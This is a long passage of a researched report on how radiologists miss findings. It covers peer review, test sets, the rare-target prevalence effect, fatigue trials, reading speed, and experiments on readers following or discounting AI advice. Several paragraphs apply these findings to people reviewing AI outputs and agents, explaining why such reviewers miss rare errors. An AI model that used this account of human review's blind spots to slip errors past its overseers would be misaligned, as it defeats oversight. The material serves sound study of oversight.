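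Critics object that peer learning no longer measures anyone's error rate. Radiologists submit cases because something went notably wrong or right, so the number of submissions can't be used to work out how many errors the department makes. Submissions rose over time in all four of Donnelly's programmes. Donnelly and colleagues took this as a sign of growing trust, which is plausible, but submissions might also rise in a department whose work was getting worse.

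Donnelly and colleagues reply that the old error rates were too inaccurate and too hard to reproduce to be worth keeping. They would handle suspected poor performance through a separate process, which might start with complaints from patients or doctors or with an unusual number of bad outcomes. For the routine evaluations that hospitals must carry out, they would measure each radiologist's participation in peer learning instead of counting errors.

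This is a good argument against keeping RADPEER's scores, given how little the reviewers in Bender's study agreed. It is a weaker argument for measuring nothing, because complaints and bad outcomes reveal only the errors that somebody eventually notices. The Montreal study produced a usable estimate for a whole department from 119 extra readings. That method takes time, since a third doctor has to compare the two reports, but a department could use it alongside peer learning without attaching the results to individuals.

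There is also little evidence that peer learning makes radiologists more accurate. Donnelly and colleagues relied on experience and staff surveys and gave no figures. *Implementation of a Peer Learning Program Replacing Score-Based Peer Review* compared the two systems within one practice on participation, the number of cases submitted and shared, the resulting improvement projects, and a survey of radiologists. A programme could do well on all of these measures while its radiologists missed as many findings as before. The evidence for scoring is no better. In Edmonton, 88% of the radiologists under review thought the process worthwhile, but only 26% said it had prompted them to read up on a subject or attend a course, and nobody tested whether they read scans more accurately afterwards.

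### Adoption and accreditation

Peer learning has nevertheless spread. Health Imaging's *Most radiologists have moved toward peer learning, but many want more standardization* covers a survey sent to more than 17,000 members of the American Roentgen Ray Society in about 2020. Only 547 replies (about 3%) were usable, and radiologists with strong feelings about peer review were probably more likely to answer, so the headline is weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

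To obtain ACR accreditation, American imaging facilities need a quality programme for their physicians. In summer 2021, according to ACR's *Bringing Peer Learning to Accreditation*, the College approved peer learning as an alternative to scoring. Under the rules as revised in March 2025, a facility that chooses scoring must allow for random selection of cases and produce statistics for each physician. A facility that chooses peer learning must set participation targets and keep the content out of individual performance evaluations. Each year it records the number of cases submitted, the share of radiologists who met their targets, whether its learning activities met its own standard, and what improvements followed. It can therefore satisfy the accreditation requirement without estimating how often its radiologists are wrong.

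By June 2026, the ACR's *RADPEER* page was advertising RADPEER QI, a successor to the College's scoring system that would combine peer review and peer learning on one platform and was due to launch that summer. Combining them may be convenient for departments that want both, but it is unclear whether radiologists will submit their mistakes as freely to a system that also grades their colleagues.

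### Test sets with known answers

A department can measure each reader's accuracy by giving them cases whose answers are already known. Britain's PERFORMS scheme has done this for breast screening since the early 1990s. Readers judge sets of difficult mammograms for which biopsies or later screens have established the right answer, then compare their results with their colleagues' anonymized results.

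Everyone who takes a test set reads the same cases, so no reader scores better because their patients were easier. A test set can also contain far more cancers than ordinary work does. An English reader who interprets the minimum of 5,000 mammograms a year will encounter roughly 45 detectable cancers, and may not learn of a missed one until it appears as an interval cancer up to three years later.

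Researchers disagree on how well test scores predict performance in practice. In the United States, Carolyn Rutter and Stephen Taplin reported in 2000 that radiologists' accuracy on a test set was only weakly related to their accuracy in the clinic. An Australian group led by BaoLin Soh concluded in 2013 that test-set results can reflect actual screening performance reasonably well. Part of the difficulty is that a reader's clinical record contains too few cancers to measure accuracy precisely, which would weaken the correlation even if the test were perfect.

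In 2008, David Gur of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues made a more direct comparison by having radiologists reread, in a laboratory, mammograms they had once read in the clinic. The radiologists did better and differed less from one another in the clinic. People evidently behave differently when they know no patient depends on the answer. Test scores are therefore better evidence of whether a reader can recognise a type of lesion than of how often that reader will overlook one during a long run of normal mammograms.

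## Rare findings, time on task and speed (2003 to 2025)

A screening reader spends hours looking at mammograms, and fewer than one in a hundred shows a cancer. Psychologists had predicted that readers would miss cancers both because cancers are rare and because the hours are long. Studies of working readers give some support to the prediction about rarity, but surprisingly little to the one about long hours.

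### The prevalence effect

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported that people searching pictures for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This became known as the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. The effect appears even when searchers can look at each picture for as long as they like.

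The tendency to miss rare targets is also hard to remove. In 2007 Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one improved detection. In that remedy, the researchers interrupted long runs of pictures that mostly had no target with short bursts in which targets were common and searchers received feedback on their answers. This also increased false alarms.

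One kind of target can be very rare even when targets in general are not. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), by Mitroff and Biggs, examined a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had little at stake, and they may have missed so many of the rarest items partly because they hardly knew what those looked like.

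### The same mammograms in a clinic and in a test

In an earlier laboratory study, in 2003, David Gur and colleagues found that prevalence made no difference to the area under radiologists' ROC curves, which suggested that radiologists might be immune to the effect of prevalence. This area is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so it measures readers' accuracy but not their threshold for reporting. When Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, as they would if that threshold had shifted.

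In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the routine screening work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital over nine months. One radiologist read each case. The additions raised cancer prevalence only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

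| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Test session, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases called abnormal | 20% | 27% |

In the clinic, the radiologists had missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). In the test session, all six readers found 7 of these 15, and each of the other 8 was found by at least one reader. The missed cancers were therefore visible to competent readers. The 30% is not an estimate of the clinic's usual miss rate, because some of the 50 were cancers that an earlier radiologist had overlooked.

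The two sessions differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient is involved. But in Gur's 2008 comparison of clinical and laboratory reading, radiologists did better in the clinic, the opposite of what Evans found. Isolating the effect of prevalence would require either a clinic where half the women have cancer or a laboratory session with thousands of normal mammograms. The Boston study is the best evidence that rarity causes misses in real screening, but it is one study with 15 misses in the clinic.

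### A stricter threshold and a shorter search

A reader who requires more evidence before reporting a rare finding isn't necessarily making a mistake. Suppose an image has a suspicious feature that is L times as likely to appear if the woman has cancer as if she does not. To keep the total harm from errors as low as possible, the reader should recall her when

L > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

where p is the prevalence, F is the harm done by a false alarm and M is the harm done by a miss. At 50% prevalence the first factor is 1, and at 0.5% it is 199. If both kinds of error were equally bad, the evidence would have to be 199 times as strong at the lower prevalence. But if a missed cancer is 199 times as bad as a needless recall, the two factors cancel out and the threshold should be low. The danger is that readers adjust to the rarity of cancer without giving enough weight to the harm of missing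 one.

Laboratory studies consistently find that searchers need stronger evidence to report a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. At low prevalence, searchers' thresholds for reporting a target were stricter by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), but their ability to tell targets from other things showed no consistent change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The estimated shift may be too large, because smaller studies tended to find larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Few of the experiments tested prevalences below 1%.

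The shift was larger when searchers were told after each picture whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that nothing was there. In some tasks, such as spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only with this feedback. Screening readers rarely get such prompt feedback, so the effect may be smaller in a clinic than in many laboratory studies.

A stricter threshold may not fully explain the Boston result. In the standard model of such decisions, if readers had gone from catching 88% of cancers to 70% only by raising their threshold, their false alarm rate would have fallen from 27% to about 10%, but it fell only to 20%. That figure is based on ten false alarms, so some of the gap could be chance, but the radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly in the clinic.

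Wolfe's later model allows for this by adding a second threshold, which determines when a searcher gives up. When targets are rare, people give up sooner. Eye-tracking studies described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that searchers looked at fewer objects in each picture as prevalence fell.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose another cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Sixty people searched for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. However, people took longer to decide that a display had no target when their minds wandered, and low prevalence made them decide faster,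 so mind wandering can't explain the early quitting. It is also unclear how far a result from online volunteers looking at over 1,400 sets of letters applies to professionals.

### Reading order and the CO-OPS trial

During the Second World War, British radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps at once. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Psychologists call this decline with time on task the vigilance decrement, and it has influenced working rules. British guidance for cervical screening calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and European airport security rules call for one every 20 to 30 minutes. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024)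 reports 608 studies of the subject and only four that had tested it in real working conditions.

The largest test is the CO-OPS trial, which Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) describe in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*. (Cooper and colleagues used the trial's records for their analysis of blinding.) In England, two readers normally read each batch of mammograms in the same order. If readers tire, the women at the end of the batch get two tired readers. Reversing the order for one reader would give each woman at least one relatively fresh reader.

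The trial ran for a year at 46 centres and covered 1,194,147 women. The 360 readers were 186 radiologists, 143 specially trained radiographers and 31 breast clinicians. Just before a reader opened each batch, software randomly assigned its two readers to see it in the same order or in opposite orders. Both readers saw half of the same-order batches in reverse order, so that nobody could tell a batch's group from its direction. The median batch contained 35 women.

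| | Opposite order | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 596,642 | 597,505 |
| Cancers detected | 5,272 (0.88%) | 5,212 (0.87%) |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

Reversing the order made no detectable difference. The team designed the trial to detect an increase of one cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points, which excludes an increase that large. Readers did not follow the planned order for 13% of the women in the opposite-order group, but this could have hidden only a small effect.

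The researchers then looked at how individual first readers changed during a batch. The cancer detection rate was the same at the 40th case as at the first, but the share of women the reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, which means there were fewer false alarms.

That analysis did not include interval cancers, so it could not measure sensitivity. The 2024 study added three years of follow-up and counted batches as one when the reader took no 20-minute break between them. Sensitivity did not fall over as many as 200 consecutive cases, which took most readers more than two hours. The fall in recalls also appeared when readers went through the batches in reverse order, so it cannot be explained by more suspicious mammograms coming first.

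In a Norwegian study, *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance whether they read short or long batches*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists and found a small loss in performance. The table shows estimates from the two studies' statistical models.

| Cases since the last break | England: women the reader would recall | England: seconds per case | Norway: readings that were false alarms | Norway: sensitivity |
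|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (10th case in Norway) | 4.66% | 73.7 | 5.4% | 88.6% |
| 100th | 3.69% | 60.6 | 4.6% | 86.9% |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55.1 | 3.9% | 84.8% |

Norwegian readers detected 4.0 cancers per 1,000 readings at the 10th case in a batch and 3.6 at the 200th, while their false alarms fell by about 15 per 1,000. The drop in detection may be partly an artefact, because staff at some centres seem to have told readers about suspicious cases so that they could read those first. That would leave fewer obvious cancers for later. Backmann and colleagues excluded the first three cases in each batch for this reason, but some flagged cases may have come later. The study also counted a cancer as missed only if the other reader caught it, because it did not include interval cancers.

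Both sets of results fit readers becoming stricter about whom they recall as the session goes on. If English readers begin by recalling women with very slight signs, becoming stricter at first removes almost only false alarms. Norwegian readers may have started from a point where the same shift also meant missing some cancers. They also read faster, and in the Norwegian model the shorter time per case accounted for about 17% of the decline in detected cancers.

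### Why screening readers differ from laboratory subjects

The most important difference from Mackworth's clock task is probably that a mammogram stays on the screen, so a reader whose mind wanders can look again. Mackworth's observers missed a jump of the clock hand if their attention lapsed for a second. Screening readers also set their own pace and usually choose when to take breaks. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners, detection declined over time only when the workload was high.

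Screening readers are also trained professionals with high caseloads who take annual test sets and have their missed cancers audited. They have a stronger reason to care about the result than a volunteer watching for a clock hand to jump. Short batches are a less convincing explanation. A batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, which might be too short for a decline to show, but the 2024 study covered much longer sessions. Neither English study isolated the effect of training, motivation or control over the pace, so nobody knows which matters most.

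The findings may not extend even to other kinds of breast imaging. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* found that readers' overall accuracy tended to worsen in batches of more than 50 scans. Someone who reviews an AI's finished documents at their own pace is more like a mammogram reader, while someone who watches an AI agent's actions scroll past and must intervene in time is more like a radar operator. The English results offer little reassurance about the second kind of reviewer.

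### Speed, shifts and interruptions

In a malpractice case from 2020, a lawyer used keystroke records to argue that a radiologist had been careless. The radiologist had spent 6 minutes 27 seconds on a CT scan of the head and neck, or about half a second per image, and had missed bleeding around the brain. But typical workloads leave radiologists less than one second per CT image, by a rough calculation. In one study, the number of images that staff radiologists had to interpret per minute of the working day rose from 2.9 in 1999 to 16.1 in 2010.

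The most direct experiment on speed tested only five radiologists. When Sokolovskaya and colleagues had them read at twice their usual speed, their major misses rose from an average of 1.2 to 3.2 per 12 studies, though one of the five missed less at the higher speed.

Hanna and colleagues studied almost 3 million cases from a company that reads scans remotely. Shifts with at least one significant error averaged 13 examinations an hour, compared with 11 for shifts without one. But radiologists have more chances to make an error on a busier shift, even if speed has no effect on accuracy. Errors were most frequent about nine hours into a shift. Krupinski's group found that radiologists detected fractures and lung nodules less accurately after a day of reading. In a study of night work, most of the 32 recently qualified radiologists made more errors on body CT scans at night than during the day,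 but 10 made fewer.

Interruptions are common. On-call radiologists in one study received an average of 72 phone calls in a 12-hour night shift and spent 108 minutes on them. Researchers have linked interruptions to lower accuracy, but it is unclear how many a reader can tolerate.

Planned breaks make readers feel less tired, but their effect on the readers' work is less certain. In *Take a break*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2023) studied 45 British readers who interpreted 40 three-dimensional breast scans in an average of 106 minutes. Those who had a break reported less fatigue (33% compared with 44%). The fuller account, also called *Take a break*, found no significant difference in accuracy, though a difference would be hard to detect with so few readers and cases.

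This evidence suggests that very fast reading and very long shifts cause errors, but it doesn't show where to set a limit. Readers differ widely, and a safe speed for an obvious fracture may be much too fast for a faint nodule. Limits on speed also conflict with limits on shift length, since radiologists who read more slowly need longer shifts to finish the same work. As of 2022, the American College of Radiology had no standard for minimum reading time. Some radiologists have proposed limiting shifts to 8 to 10 hours. The 80-hour weekly limit for American trainee doctors is a discouraging precedent. Bertrand Bell, who led the New York commission behind it, later said he had worked out the figure "on my porch". A meta-analysis of such limits found no consistent benefit to patients.

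### A reviewer with 1,000 AI outputs

Suppose a person reviews 1,000 AI outputs, 10 of which are wrong. That 1% error rate is about the same as the prevalence of cancer in English screening or in the Boston clinic. If the reviewer missed errors at the rate the Boston radiologists missed cancers in the clinic, they would miss 3 of the 10. At the miss rate from the test session, they would miss about 1. The rates for text or code could be quite different, but a reviewer's score on a test full of errors may overstate the share of errors they would catch when errors are rare.

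If a better AI gets only 1 output in 1,000 wrong, at most 1 error gets through, so users are better off than before even if the reviewer catches nothing. But the reviewer also catches far fewer errors. In the first case, the reviewer caught 7 errors, or one for every 143 outputs read. With the better AI, if the catch rate fell to the 27% that players managed for the rarest items in the baggage game, the reviewer would read about 3,700 outputs for each error caught.

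Having software remove outputs that are almost certainly right makes errors more common among the rest, but only slightly unless it removes nearly all the correct ones. Wolfe made this point about mammography in a 2025 editorial quoted by Hall (2025) in *Mammography Study*. If 0.4% of women have cancer, removing half of the cases raises the prevalence among the rest to only 0.8%. To reach 10%, the software would have to remove about 96% of the normal mammograms without discarding any cancers. For the 1,000 AI outputs, removing half of the correct ones would raise the prevalence of errors from 1% to 2%, so an organisation that wants a much higher rate would probably have to plant known errors among the outputs.

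## What readers do when the AI is wrong (2019 to 2026)

The CAD experiments suggested that readers find fewer cancers when the software fails to mark them, but the researchers could not randomly assign readers to the two groups. Later studies examined the same question with readers who used modern AI or advice they believed came from AI. Some found that radiologists followed wrong advice, while others found that they gave too little weight to good advice.

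### Advice that was wrong on purpose

The most widely quoted figures come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, presented as the output of a new AI product that the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

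| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 37-point gap in the last row may combine a benefit from right suggestions with a harm from wrong ones. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) and most later accounts describe it as a fall in accuracy from 82% to 45.5%, but the experiment had no unaided readings. It compared mammograms with right suggestions to different mammograms with wrong ones, so nobody knows how the same radiologists would have rated either set without suggestions. If the very experienced radiologists would have rated 65% of each set correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 17 points and wrong ones lowered it by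 about 20. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder.

Wrong suggestions almost certainly did some harm, because even inexperienced radiologists are very unlikely to rate only a fifth of mammograms correctly by themselves. The comparison between groups is also more reliable, because all three groups saw the same wrong suggestions. When the supposed AI chose too high a category, inexperienced readers scored 4.0 on the study's measure of bias, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and very experienced readers 1.2.

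*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions against applying the percentages directly to practice, because the study measured responses to supposed AI advice, not to a working product. The error rate is another reason for caution. Almost one in three suggestions was wrong, which gave readers plenty of chances to become suspicious, so they might rely even more on a real product that is rarely wrong.

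### When the AI misses a cancer

The study that Pesapane cited, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, July 2026), does have an unaided comparison. Its ten readers came from the British screening service and had a median of 14 years' experience. They judged 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI, while cameras tracked their eyes. The AI outlined any region it scored 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on nearly half of them. It had missed the cancer in 14 and marked something harmless in another 14.

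On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (about ten cancers) when reading alone to 39% (five or six) with the AI. On the normal mammograms the AI had falsely marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

Because everyone read without AI first, the study can't fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second reading. If readers had become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, they would have found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms, as they did. Their recalls of normal cases that the AI had falsely marked fell by 18 points. A general shift of that size would account for more than half of the 32-point drop in detection of cancers the AI missed.

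The AI could also have caused both changes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal case in which the AI displayed three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something for recall when they read it alone, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them. If so, they were following the AI on the normal cases as well as on the cancers, and following it happened to help on the normal ones. Paola Clauser, a Viennese radiologist quoted in Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, took a more flattering view and credited the readers with good judgement about false marks.

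The eye-tracking results leave it unclear why readers detected fewer of the cancers that the AI missed when they used it. On those cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Pesapane attributes the missed detections to this difference, but a 6% drop seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. That would be a decision error in the 1978 scheme.

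The mix of cases was also very different from that in ordinary screening. Two-thirds of the women had cancer, and the AI missed more than a third of the cancers. The result therefore estimates what happens when an AI misses a cancer, but not how often it misses one. It might understate the effect of a miss, because only six of the 20 normal mammograms had no marks, which made the absence of a mark weak evidence that a woman had no cancer. In real screening, an unmarked mammogram is nearly always cancer-free, so the readers, who had little experience with AI, would have more reason to rely on the absence of a mark.

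False alarms from AI mislead some readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. The table shows how often they rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI had raised a false alarm on it.

| Readers | Without AI | With the AI's false alarm |
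|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Each group had about three readers, so one unusual reader could change any row. But the pattern agrees with the Dratsch experiment, in which inexperienced readers were also the most easily influenced to see something suspicious.

### Anchoring and automation bias

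Researchers often use "anchoring" and "automation bias" interchangeably, but the terms mean different things. Anchoring refers to how far a judgement moves towards an answer seen beforehand, whether or not that answer is right and regardless of its source. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's answer over other evidence, and researchers usually measure it by the errors that result.

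Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured the two separately. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 small images of tissue. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on display. A standard measure of how much advice moves a person is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

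If an expert first estimates 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50%, the expert has moved halfway towards the advice, so the weight is 0.5. If the true figure is 55%, this move brought the expert closer to the truth, so being moved by advice is not in itself a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of family doctors assessing cancer risk in which the figure was 54%.

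The ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, so the team used a regression to estimate how much each estimate contributed to the final answer. The AI's estimate counted for almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. Time pressure increased the AI's influence, but the expert's own estimate still counted for slightly more. The team separately counted cases of automation bias, in which an expert's first estimate was right but wrong advice led to a wrong final answer. The rate was about 7%, even though the AI improved performance overall. Time pressure did not make these cases more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

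The regression probably exaggerates the AI's influence. People who repeat an estimate after two weeks seldom give the same number. Both the second estimate and the AI's figure depend on the true percentage, so they would be correlated even if the expert ignored the AI. A second unaided round would have shown how much of the apparent anchoring occurs without the AI.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Pesapane's own group in Milan that compared showing readers the AI's category before and after they decided. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first alone and then, at least a month later, with AI. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, making them wrong but plausible. For half of the altered cases, readers saw the AI's category before deciding, and they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). For the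 other half, they decided first and could then revise, and in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%) they changed a correct answer to the AI's wrong one.

The Milan group calls the second behaviour anchoring, although these readers abandoned their initial answer. In the pathology study, the same behaviour counts as automation bias. The 61 reversals are a stronger result than the 65 errors. Radiologists often differ by one category without any advice, so some of the errors might have occurred anyway, but every reversal began with a correct answer. It is discouraging that deciding first seems to have protected readers so little.

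The 34% and the 7% measure different things. The Milan researchers planted errors that were hard to spot, and half of their cases were cancers. They had only two readers at each level of experience. The least experienced pair followed the advice they saw first in 41.7% of the altered cases, and the most experienced pair did so in 30.0%.

### Better on average

Some of the experiments most favourable to AI did not single out the cases it got wrong. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 screening radiologists on 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, though either change could be due to chance. The radiologists took about as long with AI as without it.

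The radiologists also searched differently with AI. Their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area, compared with 11.1% without it, and rested on the cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and on average it was, but a narrower search is efficient only if the AI points to the right places. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that the team acknowledged that steering readers' eyes this way may raise concerns about automation bias.

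This result is compatible with that of Taib and colleagues. Suppose an AI misses 10 of 100 cancers, and readers' detection rate for those ten falls by 32 percentage points because the AI marked nothing. They miss about three cancers they would otherwise have found. If the AI's marks help them find five more of the other 90, they still find about two more cancers overall. A study that reports only the average would show this small improvement but not the three additional misses.

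*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports that after people reading X-rays saw the AI's feedback, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when it was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the feedback improves accuracy overall as long as the AI is right more than about 26% of the time. For the students in the group, who gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, it would have to be right more than 42% of the time. Most products on sale should easily be right that often, which is a good argument for using them. That argument doesn't extend to a reviewer whose job is to catch the remaining errors, because the feedback made readers less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong.

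Readers seem to have some sense of how good their AI is. In a 2023 experiment, 30 readers judged 120 chest films, half of them with lung cancer, and then judged them again with either a well-trained or a poorly trained AI. RSNA notes that the two groups had performed equally well before using AI. Those with the better AI then changed their decisions more often (67% compared with 59%), according to AuntMinnie's *AI improves lung cancer detection on chest radiographs*, and ended up more accurate. The difference is modest, and adjusting to an AI's general quality is easier than recognising a particular case it got wrong.

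Radiologists who contradict an AI are often right. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances involving children with brittle bones, and the radiologists were right in 76. These figures cover only instances where most of the radiologists objected, so they don't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists accepted. In the same study, agreement between readers rose from 0.52 to 0.74 (on a scale where 1 is perfect) when all of them used the AI. Higher agreement is good if the readers agree on the correct answer, but it also means that two reviewers who use the same AI are less independent than they seem, so the second may add less than the double-reading figures suggest.

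### Too little weight on a good AI

The largest experiment on the subject reached almost the opposite conclusion from the studies of automation bias. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first issued in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's history. The AI gave the probability that each disease was present. The researchers judged everyone against the average opinion of five senior chest specialists.

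By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18% of the way towards the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. The patient's history, which the AI did not have, reduced their error by 4%.

On average, the AI's helpful and harmful effects cancelled out. The AI helped when it was confident that a disease was absent, but hurt when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who would have been unsure without it, but hurt those who would have been confident that nothing was wrong. Radiologists who correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own assessment would not, on average, do worse for having it, so these radiologists must have been combining the two badly.

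To find out how, the team fitted a model based on odds, the chance that a disease is present divided by the chance that it is not:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(reader's own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the patient had the disease than if the patient did not. For a reader who weighs everything correctly, b and d both equal 1, provided that the strength includes only what the AI adds to what the reader already knows. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI "automation neglect".

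Suppose that 20% of patients have a disease, and that a reader puts one patient's chance of having it at 50% while the AI puts it at 2%. If the two judgements rest on separate evidence, the reader should lower their estimate to about 8%. With the estimated weights, the reader lowers it only to 34%.

The second mistake was another form of the correlated-error problem. Readers treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had read. Suppose a reader has noticed a faint shadow, judged it harmless and put the chance of disease at 10%. The AI then reports 40%, perhaps because of that shadow. In the model, the reader raises the estimate to 16%, although the AI may have added nothing new.

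The two mistakes partly offset each other. A reader who gave full weight to the AI and still treated its prediction as separate evidence would have gone from 10% to 23%. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore help when its prediction is confident and correct, but could make their readings worse when the prediction only repeats something they have already considered. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, unless people can learn to avoid both mistakes.

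Their standard is expert opinion rather than proof of disease, though the results held up when they defined it in other ways. The weights are averages over people who differed a great deal, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI. The model may not describe every kind of advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 members of the public to judge from photographs whether people were over 21. An AI then told them only which answer was more likely. They changed their judgments most when it contradicted a view they had held with confidence, a pattern that two other models fitted better. The participants were not experts, but many AI systems also give only the more likely answer, without a probability.

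There are signs that radiologists underweight AI in real screening too. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* covers a Swedish study in which radiologists decided in a consensus discussion whether to recall women flagged by a radiologist or an AI.

| Flagged by | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | About 5 |
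| AI | 4.6% | 22% | About 10 |
| One radiologist and AI | 38.6% | 25% | About 97 |

An AI flag was twice as likely as a radiologist's flag to lead to a cancer diagnosis, although the panels acted on it a third as often. This comparison comes from the last column, which multiplies the other two. It is better evidence that radiologists undervalued the AI than the 22% alone, because a panel that recalls only the most convincing AI flags will find more cancer among those it recalls. These figures don't show how many cancers were among the AI flags that the panels dismissed.

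People may also be more willing to contradict a machine than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers saw a first opinion from either a person or an AI. When that opinion was wrong, their odds of reaching the right final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. They also dismissed a few of the AI's correct findings. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

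### Five years of scans in one hospital system

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens as radiologists get used to an AI over several years, which experiments can't show. The researchers collected 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. An American hospital system introduced the AI at eight sites between 2019 and 2022, and the researchers had its predictions for 53,880 of the scans. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area.

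Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. The paper's interpretation is that radiologists accept negative results more readily. But about nine in ten of these scans show no clot, so radiologists would agree with most negative results even without seeing the AI's output.

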